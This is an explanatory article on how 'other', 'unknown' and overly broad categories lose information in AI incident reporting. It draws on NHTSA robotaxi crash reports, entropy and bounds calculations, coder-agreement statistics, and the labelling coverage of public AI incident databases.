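# Catch-all categories and information loss in AI incident reporting

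## What is a catch-all category, and how are AI incidents reported?

An incident reporting scheme collects accounts of things that went wrong in order to count them, compare them and help prevent more. Aviation and computer security have long had such schemes, and regulators, researchers and companies now run them for artificial intelligence. Most schemes use a list of headings to classify events. A catch-all category is a heading that covers many different kinds of events. It may be labelled "other", "unspecified" or "unknown", or it may be a heading too broad to distinguish much between events. A report filed under one still counts toward the total, but a reader who has only the heading cannot tell what happened.

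A small example is a crash in Austin, Texas, in October 2025, when one of Tesla's self-driving taxis hit something. Tesla reported the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. In the field for what the car hit, Tesla entered "Other, see Narrative", but it had marked the narrative, the written account of the crash, as confidential. *Tesla reports another Robotaxi crash*, an article on the electric-vehicle news site Electrek, gives the few remaining details, which were that the car was going straight and the report listed no injuries. In March 2026 Tesla refiled the report and made the narrative public, but still listed the object as "Other, see Narrative". According to the narrative in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a web copy of the filing, the car had turned left onto a residential street, and its side mirror struck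 the hitch of a dump trailer that stood in a driveway with the hitch sticking out into the road.

Tesla could have chosen another heading. NHTSA's guide to the data, *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), lists sixteen possible answers to the question, including "Other Fixed Object". Tesla had used that answer a month earlier for a car that ran into a metal chain at a parking lot entrance. If it had done the same for the hitch, a reader without the narrative would have known that the car hit something stationary that was not a vehicle, a person, an animal, a pole or a tree. That reader could also have compared the two crashes and asked whether the software misses thin obstacles.

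The heading "Other, see Narrative" doesn't support such a guess. Platform Aeronaut shows a second Tesla report under the same heading, and its details match a November 2025 crash in which a scooter rider bumped into the back of a car waiting at a red light. So the heading apparently covers both a moving car that hit an obstacle and a stopped car that someone else hit. Tesla's choice of heading for the hitch crash was not clearly wrong, because a trailer has wheels and a careful person might doubt that it counts as "fixed". Electrek took the words "see the narrative" as a refusal to answer, but they are part of a standard answer on NHTSA's list.

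### Terms and schemes

An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which an AI system caused or helped to cause harm, but definitions differ. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ones and finds that the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, and the European Union's AI Act both require that harm has actually occurred. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, also includes near misses, which are events that would have caused harm if circumstances had been slightly different. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. It uses a separate term, "issue", for a harm that has yet to occur or that nobody has yet detected.

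A report is one party's account of an incident, and several reports can describe the same one. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, their database held more than 750 incidents based on more than 3,000 reports. A taxonomy is the set of headings under which a scheme files its incidents, together with their definitions and the relations between them. Within a report, a structured field is a question that the reporter answers by choosing from a fixed list or entering a value in a set format, such as a car's speed. These answers are easy to count. The narrative is the free-text account, which is slow to read but has room for facts that the form's designer did not think to ask about.

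Three main kinds of scheme record AI incidents. Public databases draw on news stories and submissions. OECD's *Tesla Robotaxis Involved in Multiple Crashes in Austin Despite Safety Monitors* (2025), for instance, is a single database entry that covers several crashes and lists the harm types "Physical (injury)" and "Economic/Property". Other schemes legally require companies to report to an authority, as Tesla must to NHTSA. AI companies also publish reports on people who misused their models for fraud, hacking or propaganda, and the company that detects the misuse also classifies it and decides what to publish. The quality of the data depends partly on how far a scheme can compel answers. The Georgetown research center CSET found that voluntary reporting in health care had left incidents out and produced data that analysts could not compare.

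### From event to statistic

An event goes through several steps before it becomes a number in a table, and detail can be lost at each one. NHTSA's scheme is a convenient example because the agency describes the scheme's weaknesses in some depth.

An incident can be reported only if someone notices it. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a maker whose cars send back extensive sensor data may learn of a crash almost at once, while a maker of simpler driver-assistance systems may hear of it only if the owner complains. The first company can report more crashes because it detects more of them. Software has the same problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Near misses are especially easy to overlook because no system for detecting them in AI is widely used.

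Then someone decides whether the event is reportable. NHTSA requires a report only if the automation was in use within 30 seconds of the crash and the damage or injury passes a threshold. Companies must report the most severe crashes within five days, whether or not they have verified the facts, so first reports often contain unknowns. A company that learns more must send an update, but it does not have to seek out missing information, so a field marked "unknown" in the first report may well stay that way.

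The company then chooses a category and decides what to keep from the public. Fortune (2026) describes how Tesla could report that crashes had occurred while withholding every narrative detail as confidential business information. NHTSA still received the narratives. In the hitch case, the information was lost to outside readers, because the category referred them to a narrative they could not see.

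In many schemes, a coder (a person or program other than the reporter) then reads the narrative and assigns or corrects the category. NHTSA mostly skips this step. It publishes what companies submit, apart from redactions and a few fields that it generates itself. That would explain why the hitch crash remains under "Other" although the text beside it names the object. Coding has limits. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced the variation between people who classified the same AI incidents, but did not remove it. A coder also cannot restore information that the narrative never contained, as the CDC (2026) medical coding guidelines note about patients' records.

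Vague or missing details can also distort counts. NHTSA's charts leave out any report whose latest answer on the type of automation is "Unknown, see Narrative", so one vague field removes the whole crash from the charts. Two reports of the same crash may also count as two crashes if they lack the details needed to match them.

The last step is to act on the data. NHTSA asks for enough basic information to pick out the crashes that deserve follow-up, but even this modest aim can depend on the narrative. After Tesla made its narratives public, Electrek (2026) noticed that a car in Dallas had hit a metal chain in the same maneuver as the Austin car eight months earlier. The heading "Other Fixed Object" could have shown that both cars hit objects, but not that the same failure had happened twice.

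### Five kinds of vague answer

"Other" and "unknown" answers involve at least five problems with different causes, though people often describe them as one problem of poor data. A remedy for one may do nothing for another. The table illustrates each problem with the hitch crash, using invented entries in the second column.

| Kind | How the crash might have appeared | Why the detail is absent | What would help |
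|---|---|---|---|
| Other specified | "Other: trailer hitch sticking into the street" | The reporter knows, but the list has no heading for it | A text box beside "other", and a new heading if the same text keeps coming up |
| Unspecified | "Hit something at the roadside" | The report is too thin to choose among headings that may exist | A follow-up question while memories and logs are fresh |
| Unknown to the reporter | "Unknown": the car logged an impact, but no camera caught the object | The reporter does not have the fact | Another source, such as a witness; sometimes nothing |
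| Missing value | An empty box | Nobody recorded a reason | Separate marks for "unknown", "not applicable" and "withheld" |
| Over-broad heading | "Object" | The list puts unlike events together | Splitting the heading, or adding a second question |

Medicine has long had separate names for the top two rows. In Unbound Medicine's *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide*, an introduction to the US diagnosis codes, "not elsewhere classified" means that no specific code exists for the condition, such as sepsis caused by an organism that is not on the list. "Not otherwise specified" means that the record has too little information for a more specific code, as when it just says "infection". WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide*, which covers the current international classification of diseases, also has separate entries for the two terms. Adding codes to the list can help only with the first problem, and asking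 the doctor for more detail can help only with the second.

Paeth and colleagues distinguish information that is unavailable to the reporter, though the developer may hold it, from information that is unattainable to anyone, for example because someone has destroyed the logs. They conclude that even mandatory reporting will leave gaps. A form can still let people report the part they know. NHTSA's list of lighting conditions includes "Dark - Unknown Lighting", for reporters who know it was dark but are unsure about the street lights. One taxonomy in the AI Incident Database similarly marks each label as "known" or "potential".

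A blank field is harder to interpret than an explicit "unknown". In NHTSA's data, a blank serial number usually means that the company gave the standard vehicle identification number instead, but it can also mean that the company knew neither number. Readers can tell which only by checking the neighboring fields. The agency resolves much of this ambiguity with companion fields that mark an answer as unknown or confidential. A confidential answer does not belong in any of the five rows, because the detail exists and the authority has it.

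Over-broad headings are the easiest to overlook because they look like proper answers, and a count of "other" and "unknown" entries will miss them. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* labels five of the seventeen as collisions with a fixed object: a fence, a chain, a construction barricade and, twice, a curb. According to the narratives, a remote human operator had taken over driving in the fence and barricade crashes. Those two crashes are therefore not evidence of how well the software sees obstacles, but the heading does not distinguish them from the other three.

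### Why every list needs a residual heading

Even a well-designed list of categories will probably need an "other". In *Sorting Things Out*, a study of how classifications work in practice, Bowker and Star (1999) describe the ideal system as complete, meaning that it covers everything in the part of the world it describes. No working system they had looked at met their requirements for an ideal one, and they doubted that any could.

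Reporting schemes include a catch-all category because someone writes the list of headings before the events happen. When an event fits none of them, the scheme can reject the report, file it under a heading that does not fit, or offer a residual heading such as "other". Rejecting the report loses the event. Filing it under the wrong heading creates false precision, because the report gets a specific category without the knowledge to support it. That is arguably worse than "other", since later readers have no reason to distrust the category.

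Designers can also widen the headings until everything fits, but this only moves the vagueness from the catch-all category to the headings. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether an AI taxonomy can cover every incident without overlaps and still be detailed enough to be informative. They also point out that a taxonomy of AI methods from before the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Constant revision would keep the headings current but break comparisons between years.

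Star and Bowker (2007), in *Enacting silence*, define residual categories as those that a given classification system cannot formally represent. This definition fits "other specified" well but "unspecified" less well, because an unspecified case may belong under an existing heading, with too little information to place it there. Star (2010), in *Residual Categories*, also includes "don't know", "refused to answer", "not stated" and "incoherent". Even one of these labels can cover people in very different situations. For example, an "incoherent" survey answer may come from someone with Alzheimer's disease, a speaker of a minority language, or someone who is sick of surveys. Star argues that nobody can tell such cases apart without investigating further.

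Classification schemes usually decide what goes in the residual category by frequency. Star's example is the occupation list shared by Australia and New Zealand, which had 77 "not elsewhere classified" groups for jobs with too few holders to merit their own code. Under that rule, "Prime Minister" goes in a residual group, and a rare case of bubonic plague would too if diseases were classified in a similar way. This is a more serious defect in a scheme meant to give warning than in a census, because a new kind of failure is rare when it first appears. Star writes that in the early years of AIDS, the cases among blood transfusion recipients and health care workers did not fit the picture of a disease of gay men, and they stayed unknown and "not elsewhere categorized" for several years.

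## How much information does a vague category lose?

The loss depends on what the category contains. A reader who knows that "other" holds only one kind of incident loses nothing, but if it holds twenty kinds, the reader can only guess which one occurred. Information theory, the mathematical study of uncertainty and communication, can express the loss as a number. Because that number is an average, it can be small even when readers can no longer identify the most important incidents.

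### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about an answer before learning it. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty of one fair coin toss. *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care* gives the example of a doctor who thinks four diagnoses are equally likely. The entropy is 2 bits, since two well-chosen yes-or-no questions would identify the right one. If the doctor is certain of one diagnosis, the entropy is zero.

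For incident reports, let T be the true type of an incident and p(t) the share of reports that describe type t. The entropy of the true types is

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

Now let C be the category that the database shows. A reader who sees C is usually less uncertain about T. To find how much uncertainty remains, take the entropy of the true types within each category and average the results, giving larger categories more weight:

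H(T|C) = Σ p(c) H(T|C = c)

This is the information that the categories have lost. The mutual information is what they have kept:

I(T;C) = H(T) − H(T|C)

If each heading contains a single true type, H(T|C) is zero. If every report sits under "other", the mutual information is zero.

The data processing inequality limits how much detail recoding can restore. If a person or program assigns a new category R by looking only at the original category C, then R can't contain more information about the incident's true type T than C does, or I(T;R) ≤ I(T;C). A program that sees only the word "other" can guess a specific type, but the guess adds no information about the incident. A coder who also reads the narrative may be able to recover the type, because the narrative is a second source of information about the event.

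The same limit applies when a scheme adopts a longer list of headings. *Entropic measures of complexity in a new medical coding system* compares two generations of US medical codes. The older one has 3,672 procedure codes and the newer one has 71,924. The paper finds that the new codes carry more information on average, assuming that doctors' records are complete and coders choose accurately. Old records do not gain this information, because if one old code corresponds to five new ones, a crosswalk (a table that maps old categories to new ones) cannot determine which of the five was right.

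### Two databases with the same residual share

Suppose people file 1,000 reports about an AI assistant in a year. Of these, 400 concern false statements, 300 privacy leaks, 200 fraud and 100 the deletion of users' files. The four types contribute 0.53, 0.52, 0.46 and 0.33 bits, so the entropy is about 1.85 bits.

In each database below, 300 reports are filed under "other". In the even database, these include 30% of every type. In the uneven database, they include half of the false statements and all of the file deletions, perhaps because the form has no heading for deletions.

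| | True number | Even database | Uneven database |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | 400 | 280 | 200 |
| Privacy leaks | 300 | 210 | 300 |
| Fraud | 200 | 140 | 200 |
| File deletions | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| "Other" | n/a | 300 | 300 |
| Information lost per report | n/a | 0.55 bits | 0.28 bits |

In the even database, "other" has the same mix of incidents as the whole, so a reader who sees "other" still faces the full 1.85 bits of uncertainty. This happens for 30% of reports, so the average loss is 0.3 × 1.85, or about 0.55 bits per report. In the uneven database, "other" contains only false statements and file deletions, in a ratio of two to one. The entropy of that mix is 0.92 bits, so the average loss is 0.3 × 0.92, or about 0.28 bits per report.

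The uneven database loses half as much information by this measure, but its counts no longer show file deletions. Entropy weights each type by how common it is, regardless of how much harm it does. The calculation also assumes that the reader knows what "other" contains, which the published counts don't show.

A better way to compare the databases is by what people can do with them. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) explains the statistician David Blackwell's theorem that one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision only if someone could produce the second by blurring the output of the first. Merging two headings is a form of blurring, so someone who can use the detailed list never gains from the merged one. But neither of the two databases above is a blurred copy of the other, so neither is better for every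 purpose. An engineer investigating file deletions finds 70 of the 100 under their own heading in the even database and none in the uneven one. An analyst studying fraud finds 140 of the 200 cases in the even database and all of them in the uneven one. As Rauh and colleagues point out, mutual information measures how much a source reveals, but not how much of that is relevant to a particular decision.

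### Late warnings and false trends

Now suppose file deletions double to 200 the next year and nothing else changes. In the even database, the count under the deletions heading rises from 70 to 140. In the uneven database, the only sign is a rise in "other" from 300 to 400, an increase of a third, which takes the residual share from 30% to about 36%.

The increase also takes longer to notice. If reports arrive independently, a count that averages n will typically vary by about √n through chance alone. An analyst might raise an alarm when a count exceeds its usual level by three times this amount. If file deletions had their own heading and everyone used it, the extra reports would set off the alarm after about one month. Under "other", where there are three times as many unrelated reports, the alarm would take a little over three months. It would show only that something in "other" had increased.

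The increase might not be real, either. The count for "other" would also reach 400 if reporters moved another 100 false statements into it. An analyst could detect this because the total would stay at 1,000 and the count for false statements would fall from 200 to 100. The evidence would be less clear in a real database, where many things change at once.

More specific reporting can also create a false trend. If the uneven database added a heading for file deletions and everyone used it, the count would jump from 0 to 100 with no change in the assistant's behavior. In South Carolina, the reported death rate from prescription opioids rose from 4.7 per 100,000 people in 2013 to 9.3 in 2014. Slavova, Delcher and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Complexities in Quantifying Rates of Fatal Opioid-Related Overdose*, attribute this mainly to better death certificates. The state had begun to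 collect drug names for every death, and the share of drug-poisoning certificates that named a specific drug rose from 57.7% to 94.4%. If the unnamed drugs had the same mix as the named ones, that change alone would have raised the rate to about 7.7, roughly two-thirds of the increase. The rest could be additional deaths or a different mix. Slavova and colleagues add that gradual improvements are harder to spot because they spread the same distortion over several years.

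Vague categories also distort comparisons between reporters. *Drug poisoning deaths in the United States, 1999–2012* (Ruhm, 2016) compared ten states whose death certificates often failed to name a drug with eleven whose certificates nearly always named one. In 2012 the two groups had similar overall death rates from drugs, but certificates mentioned opioid painkillers in 24.7% of drug deaths in the first group and 52.1% in the second. Vague certificates may not explain the whole gap, since the states may differ in other ways.

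### What the counts can establish without assumptions

A reader who knows nothing about the contents of "other" can still set limits on how common a type is. If k of N reports have the type's own heading and u are under "other", the type's true share lies between k/N, when none of the "other" reports belong to it, and (k + u)/N, when all of them do. The width of this range is u/N, the residual share. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives the general version of these limits for missing data.

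In the uneven database, false statements make up between 20% and 50% of reports, and file deletions between 0% and 30%. The true figures, 40% and 10%, are within these bounds. A database ten times as large would have the same bounds if the residual share stayed the same. The bounds also can't show that deletions doubled. There were between 0 and 300 deletions in the first year and between 0 and 400 in the second, so the number could have risen, fallen or stayed the same. The method also assumes that the specific categories are correct.

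Analysts often avoid such wide ranges by leaving out the vague reports and calculating shares from the rest. This is valid if the vague reports have the same mix as the others, which statisticians call "missing at random". In the even database, this method gives the right answer. In the uneven one, it puts file deletions at 0% and privacy leaks at 43%, when the true share of leaks is 30%. Analysts can't tell from either set of counts whether the assumption holds. In general, stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

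Wide bounds can still be useful. In 2012, according to Ruhm, US death certificates mentioned opioid painkillers in 38.6% of drug deaths and named no specific drug in 24.2%. If certificates that named any drug named all of them, the true share was between 38.6% and 62.8%. Ruhm estimated it at 54.3%, using a statistical model of the vague certificates. Sometimes the extreme case is enough to settle a question. *Smoking, education level and excess premature deaths in the USA* tested its conclusions by counting every death from an unspecified drug as an opioid death, and the main results did not change.

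A middle way is to record why each answer is missing. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) tried this with HIV data from Malawi. Treating one of the recorded reasons as random narrowed the bounds meaningfully, and treating three as random narrowed them substantially. For an AI database, suppose that 150 of the 300 vague answers are blanks, and engineers find that a software fault erased them at random. The analyst can then set those reports aside and work with the other 850, of which 150 are vague. The bounds narrow from 30 percentage points wide to about 18. This works only if the database distinguishes the blanks from the other vague answers.

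### Practical measures and their weaknesses

People who run real databases don't know the true type of every report, so they can't calculate the exact loss. Several easier measures give partial information about it.

The residual share is the easiest measure to calculate because it needs only the published counts. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,331 AI incidents involving children. For 8.4% of them, the available reporting did not support any category of harm to an individual child. But the study had already excluded incidents whose reports were too thin to code. Excluding such incidents can lower a database's residual share without adding any information about what happened.

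The residual share also counts all vague answers equally. *A composite metric for assessing data on mortality and causes of death* describes the code for "other ill-defined and unspecified causes" as useless for public policy, whereas the code for cancer at an unclear site at least shows that the person had cancer. Its index gives partly informative codes extra credit, but the amount is admittedly arbitrary. The residual share doesn't count incidents filed under overly broad headings. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, sorted 6,639 AI incidents, most of them security flaws, using a list of 20 risks from the software-security organization OWASP. One heading, "Weaponized LLM Abuse", covered 863 incidents because its definition was broad enough to include disinformation, deepfakes and other synthetic media.

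To measure the variety within "other", someone has to read a sample of its narratives, assign each a type and calculate the entropy, H. The result is easier to interpret as an effective number of types, 2 to the power H, which is the number of equally common types that would give the same uncertainty. "Other" holds the equivalent of 3.6 types in the even database and 1.9 in the uneven one. A low number suggests that one or two new headings would remove most of the vagueness, but the incidents may still be harmful. Small samples can also miss rare types. If 10 of the 300 "other" reports describe a new kind of failure, a random sample of 30 has about a one in three chance of including none of them.

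Comparing specificity across reporters can also identify those who use vague categories unusually often. Richardson, Penumaka and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Driven Approach to Defining Risk-Adjusted Coding Specificity Metrics*, compared 866 US hospitals using data on 487,775 dementia patients. They estimated how likely each patient was to receive a specific diagnosis, given characteristics such as age, length of stay and the size of the hospital. They then added up the probabilities for each hospital and flagged hospitals whose number of specific codes was far below or above that total. Adjusting for such characteristics matters because some reporters have harder cases. *Garbage codes in the Norwegian Cause of Death Registry 1996–2019* found the lowest share of vague codes among deaths in hospitals, probably because hospitals have better means of diagnosis and more of the sudden or unattended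 deaths happen elsewhere. An AI company that keeps full logs would presumably have a similar advantage over one that relies on users' complaints.

The weakness of this approach is that reporters are compared only with each other, so if all of them are too vague, none will stand out. Richardson and colleagues' model was also much better at predicting specificity for the main diagnosis than for secondary ones, where it did only slightly better than chance.

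### Agreement between coders

If two people read the same report and choose different categories, at least one of the choices is unreliable, however specific it looks. The usual measure of inter-rater agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. *SoK* (2026), a taxonomy of factors that influence cybersecurity incident response, gives the formula:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

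Here P_o is the observed share of agreement and P_e is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two coders read 100 reports and decide whether each one describes a file deletion. Both answer yes for 5 reports and no for 85. They disagree on the other 10, with each coder answering yes for 5 of them. They agree on 90 reports, so P_o is 0.90. Each coder answers yes 10% of the time, so by chance both would answer yes for 1% of reports (0.1 × 0.1) and no for 81% (0.9 × 0.9). P_e is therefore 0.82, and kappa is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. If each coder had answered yes for half of the reports, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

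Kappa can thus be low for a rare category even when coders nearly always agree. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, McFadzean, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had doctors review the medical records of 7,147 prisoners and found 247 cases of avoidable harm, or about 3.5 per 100 records. If two reviewers each marked 3.5% of the records at random, they would agree on about 93% of them, nearly always because neither had marked the record, and their kappa would be about zero. Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, a statistic that is less sensitive to uneven categories. *Getting the whole story*, which compares patients' complaints with hospital staff's reports, uses AC1 for this reason.

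Small samples can also make coders' agreement look stronger than it is. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports a kappa of 1.00, or perfect agreement, from a test of only 20 AI incidents, and treats this as strong evidence that its categories are unambiguous. Two coders who agree 90% of the time in the long run would agree on all 20 in about one test out of eight. Jiao and colleagues tested 150 incidents and found weaker agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for what had gone wrong with the system, and they treat findings that depend on the latter as provisional. Coders had particular trouble separating improper use from malicious use.

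Agreement tends to fall as categories become finer. In *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, kappa was 0.95 for the main type of incident and 0.82 one level down. Merging categories could therefore raise a scheme's agreement score while losing information. Two coders who read the same misleading narrative may also make the same mistake, so high agreement does not show that the category is correct.

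### False precision behind a low residual share

All of these measures can be misread, but the residual share is the easiest to manipulate, because a coder can lower it by replacing "other" with a guess. Suppose a program relabels every "other" report in the even database as a false statement, the most common type. The residual share falls from 30% to zero, but the information lost rises from 0.55 to 0.78 bits, because the heading for false statements, which used to be reliable, now contains a mixture of all four types. The database shows 580 false statements when there were only 400. The bounds also fail, because with nothing under "other" their width is zero and they place the share of false statements at exactly 58%.

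Lambros and Wilson describe a classifier that gave every incident a specific OWASP heading and never answered "out of scope", although about 38% of the incidents in a human-checked set belonged there. Another language model recognized about half of the out-of-scope incidents in the same set. Without the human check, the first classifier would look better because it left no incidents out of scope.

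The only direct test for false precision is to check the specific categories too. Lambros and Wilson had a reviewer classify 1,200 incidents from the text alone before seeing the labels three language models had chosen by vote. For some headings, 93% of the models' labels were right. For "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses", a narrow class of attacks on the stores of numerical data that some AI systems search, only 13% were. An analyst who knows these error rates can correct the totals for each heading, but not the individual labels. The correction cannot recover a category that the classifier never uses. It also depends on which records were checked. The precision checks covered only records from software vulnerability databases, so the accuracy of the labels on the other 342 incidents, which came from a database of AI harms written in the style of news stories, is unknown.

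## Where do public AI incident databases lose detail?

Four public databases try to cover AI incidents of every kind: the AI Incident Database, the OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AIAAIC Repository and the MIT AI Incident Tracker. Unlike NHTSA, they cannot require companies to answer questions. They rely mostly on news stories, so facts that no journalist published are usually missing before anyone categorizes the incident.

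### Who files and who codes

| Database | Who adds an incident | Who assigns the categories | How it marks doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone can submit; editors review | Outside groups, each with its own taxonomy | Depends on the taxonomy |
| OECD monitor | A program that scans the news | Language models | No mark in the published method |
| AIAAIC Repository | Anyone can submit; editors review | Editors | No separate field |
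| MIT tracker | Nobody; it reuses the AI Incident Database | Language models | One confidence rating per incident |

Anyone can submit to the AI Incident Database, but Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents it held in May 2024. The contents therefore depend partly on where a few people look. Editors added 109 incidents between February and April 2026, and Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that much of the work went into finding older cases they had missed, especially in media outside the English-speaking world. If an analyst counted every new entry as a new event, the apparent rise in incidents would come partly from this search for older cases.

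The database's core record has a title, a description, a date, and the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties. The word "alleged" has to cover every kind of doubt. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that the core editing method doesn't address uncertainty explicitly and leaves that to the taxonomies built on top of it.

The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository works in a similar way but has a wider scope. One of its records concerns smog from gas turbines at a data center of the AI company xAI. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, object that no AI application caused the smog. They also list the fields in both databases. AIAAIC has several that the AI Incident Database's core record lacks, such as country, sector, technology and purpose, but neither has a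 field for an incident's cause or severity. The two databases have only six fields in common, so merging them loses much of the structured detail in both. In September 2024, AIAAIC showed its harm categories only to premium members.

OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an almost fully automatic process. A news service called Event Registry groups articles about the same event, and language models classify the event as an incident, a hazard (something that could plausibly lead to harm) or neither. Detail can disappear at several points. If one article reports harm and two report only a danger, the monitor follows the majority and labels the event a hazard, with no sign that the articles differed. When the event enters the monitor, a model writes the summary and assigns the harm type and severity from only three articles, which a program selects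 by the ranking of the news outlets. Articles that appear more than four days later are likely to end up as a separate event, so a cause that investigators find months afterwards will probably never reach the original record.

The MIT tracker takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes how a language model reads the database's reports on an incident, assigns categories from several taxonomies and stores a short justification for each choice. The tool also rates whether the reports contained enough information to classify the incident reliably. This is more than the OECD monitor offers, but the rating applies to the whole incident, so a reader can't tell whether the doubt concerns the cause, the intent or the harm. In a pilot with ten incidents, two human experts reached only "fair" agreement on severity, and the MIT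 AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) gives incomplete reports as one likely reason.

### How many incidents have labels

The AI Incident Database has no official taxonomy. Its *List of taxonomies* has three, contributed by CSET, the Goals, Methods and Failures project, and MIT, and these groups are responsible for the contents. Sidhu and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the taxonomies answer different questions and reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. But they find that nobody has applied any of the taxonomies to the whole database.

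The taxonomies in the AI Incident Database appear to cover only some of its incidents. Incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026 (AI Incident Database, 2026). The database's *MIT* page shows labels for 988 incidents, about 61% of the database if every incident number is in use. That total is the sum of the answers on whether a human or an AI caused the incident, and the answers on timing and on intent add up to the same number. The latest totals for the other two taxonomies are from 2024, when Paeth and colleagues counted 214 incidents with CSET labels and 188 with Goals, Methods and Failures labels, out of more than 750. If annotators have added none since, each now covers roughly one incident in eight.

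The MIT figure appears to conflict with Mylius's April 2025 report that the tool had processed the full database. The labels on the AI Incident Database's website are probably an outdated copy of those on the tracker's own site. If so, Sidhu and colleagues' finding holds for anyone who filters incidents on the database's website, but perhaps not for users of the tracker. The database's website also omits the tracker's confidence ratings, so all the labels look equally certain.

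Partial coverage also loses detail, and counting "other" entries would not reveal the loss. Filtering the database by a CSET category leaves out, without warning, every incident that CSET's annotators did not reach. Filling the gap seems manageable. Pittaras and McGregor report in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* that their annotators needed three to five minutes per incident when suitable labels already existed, and 20 to 30 minutes when they had to create new ones. At that rate, one person would take between 80 and 810 hours to label 1,618 incidents.

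### "Unclear" and "maybe" in the CSET taxonomy

CSET's taxonomy mainly concerns harm. Two annotators classify each incident independently, and others review their work before publication. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page gives results for an early version covering 100 incidents.

| Question | Incidents marked unclear or unknown |
|---|---|
| Was there harm, or only a near miss? | 44 |
| Was the outcome accidental or expected? | 24 |
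| What kind of failure in the AI system contributed? | 22 |
| How severe was the harm? | 16 |
| How independently did the system operate? | 10, and apparently 9 more left blank |

The largest gap is in information about whether an incident involved actual harm. The OECD's and the EU's definitions both require it, so applying either one depends on knowing which of these 100 incidents involved harm. Annotators were sure that 41 did, but the true number could be anywhere from 41 to 85.

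Some of the definite answers are less certain than they look. Annotators recorded deaths in 8 incidents and none in the other 92, but they were instructed to answer "false" if there was no evidence of a death. The 92 could therefore include incidents in which someone died but the news stories didn't mention it.

In the current version, annotators can answer "maybe" to many questions, but the definitions on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page give the word different meanings. On whether the incident involved an AI system, "maybe" is for systems on the border between AI and ordinary automation, and only a clearer definition of AI could settle those cases. On whether customers were using the system, "maybe" usually means that the reports contain too little information, so more news coverage could settle the answer.

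Blank fields are ambiguous too. An annotator who can't tell what kind of data a system used should leave that field empty. The field for abnormal operating conditions is also usually blank, which could mean that conditions were normal or that nobody described them. CSET handles its central question, the level of harm, better. Annotators who leave that field blank or mark it "unclear" should add a note explaining why.

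No published table shows how often annotators answered "maybe", but anyone could count those answers in the AI Incident Database's weekly public download. The database's *CSETv1 Charts* page has tables for only two fields, the economic sector and the basis of any discrimination. Annotators nearly always chose a specific sector. Of 268 sector labels (an incident can have several), three are "other" and one is "unclear".

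### "Known" and "potential" causes

The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy covers what an AI system was for, which techniques it used and what technical fault led to the harm. Annotators mark a label "known" if it almost certainly applies and "potential" if it probably does. They attach the passage from the news report that supports the label and can add their reasoning, so readers can check how they chose the label.

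When Pittaras and McGregor labeled 41 incidents this way, 51% of the labels were only "potential" because the reports contained so little technical information. The current counts on the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page show that the uncertainty is mostly about how systems work. Only three labels for a system's goal are "potential", whereas the convolutional neural network, a technique common in image recognition, is "known" in 47 incidents and "potential" in 39. Journalists nearly always mention that a system recognized faces, but they seldom report what kind of network it used.

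A "potential" label is more useful than "unknown" because a researcher can count it or leave it out. But annotators judge which techniques a system probably used by looking at earlier incidents in which a system had the same goal, so the label isn't independent evidence. If most earlier face recognition incidents are labeled "convolutional neural network", the next one is likely to get that label too. Counting "potential" labels could make a common technique look more common than it is.

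GMF also adds little detail when nothing technical went wrong. Paeth and colleagues cite deepfakes, where the system does what its user wants but the user has bad intentions. Such cases are a large part of the database, since the MIT labels put 283 of 988 incidents under malicious actors and misuse. When an incident has no GMF labels, a reader can't tell whether it is outside the taxonomy's scope or annotators haven't reached it yet.

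### Broad headings in the MIT taxonomy

In the MIT labels, "other" accounts for only 8 of 988 incidents on who or what caused them, 8 on timing and 12 on intent. CSET's annotators found the intent unclear in 24 of 100 incidents. The questions and the incidents differ somewhat, but it seems unlikely that the news stories became so much clearer. The tracker's models have to choose a single category in each taxonomy, and "other" doesn't simply mean "unclear". For intent, it covers both cases where the intent wasn't specified and cases where the harm could arise with or without intent.

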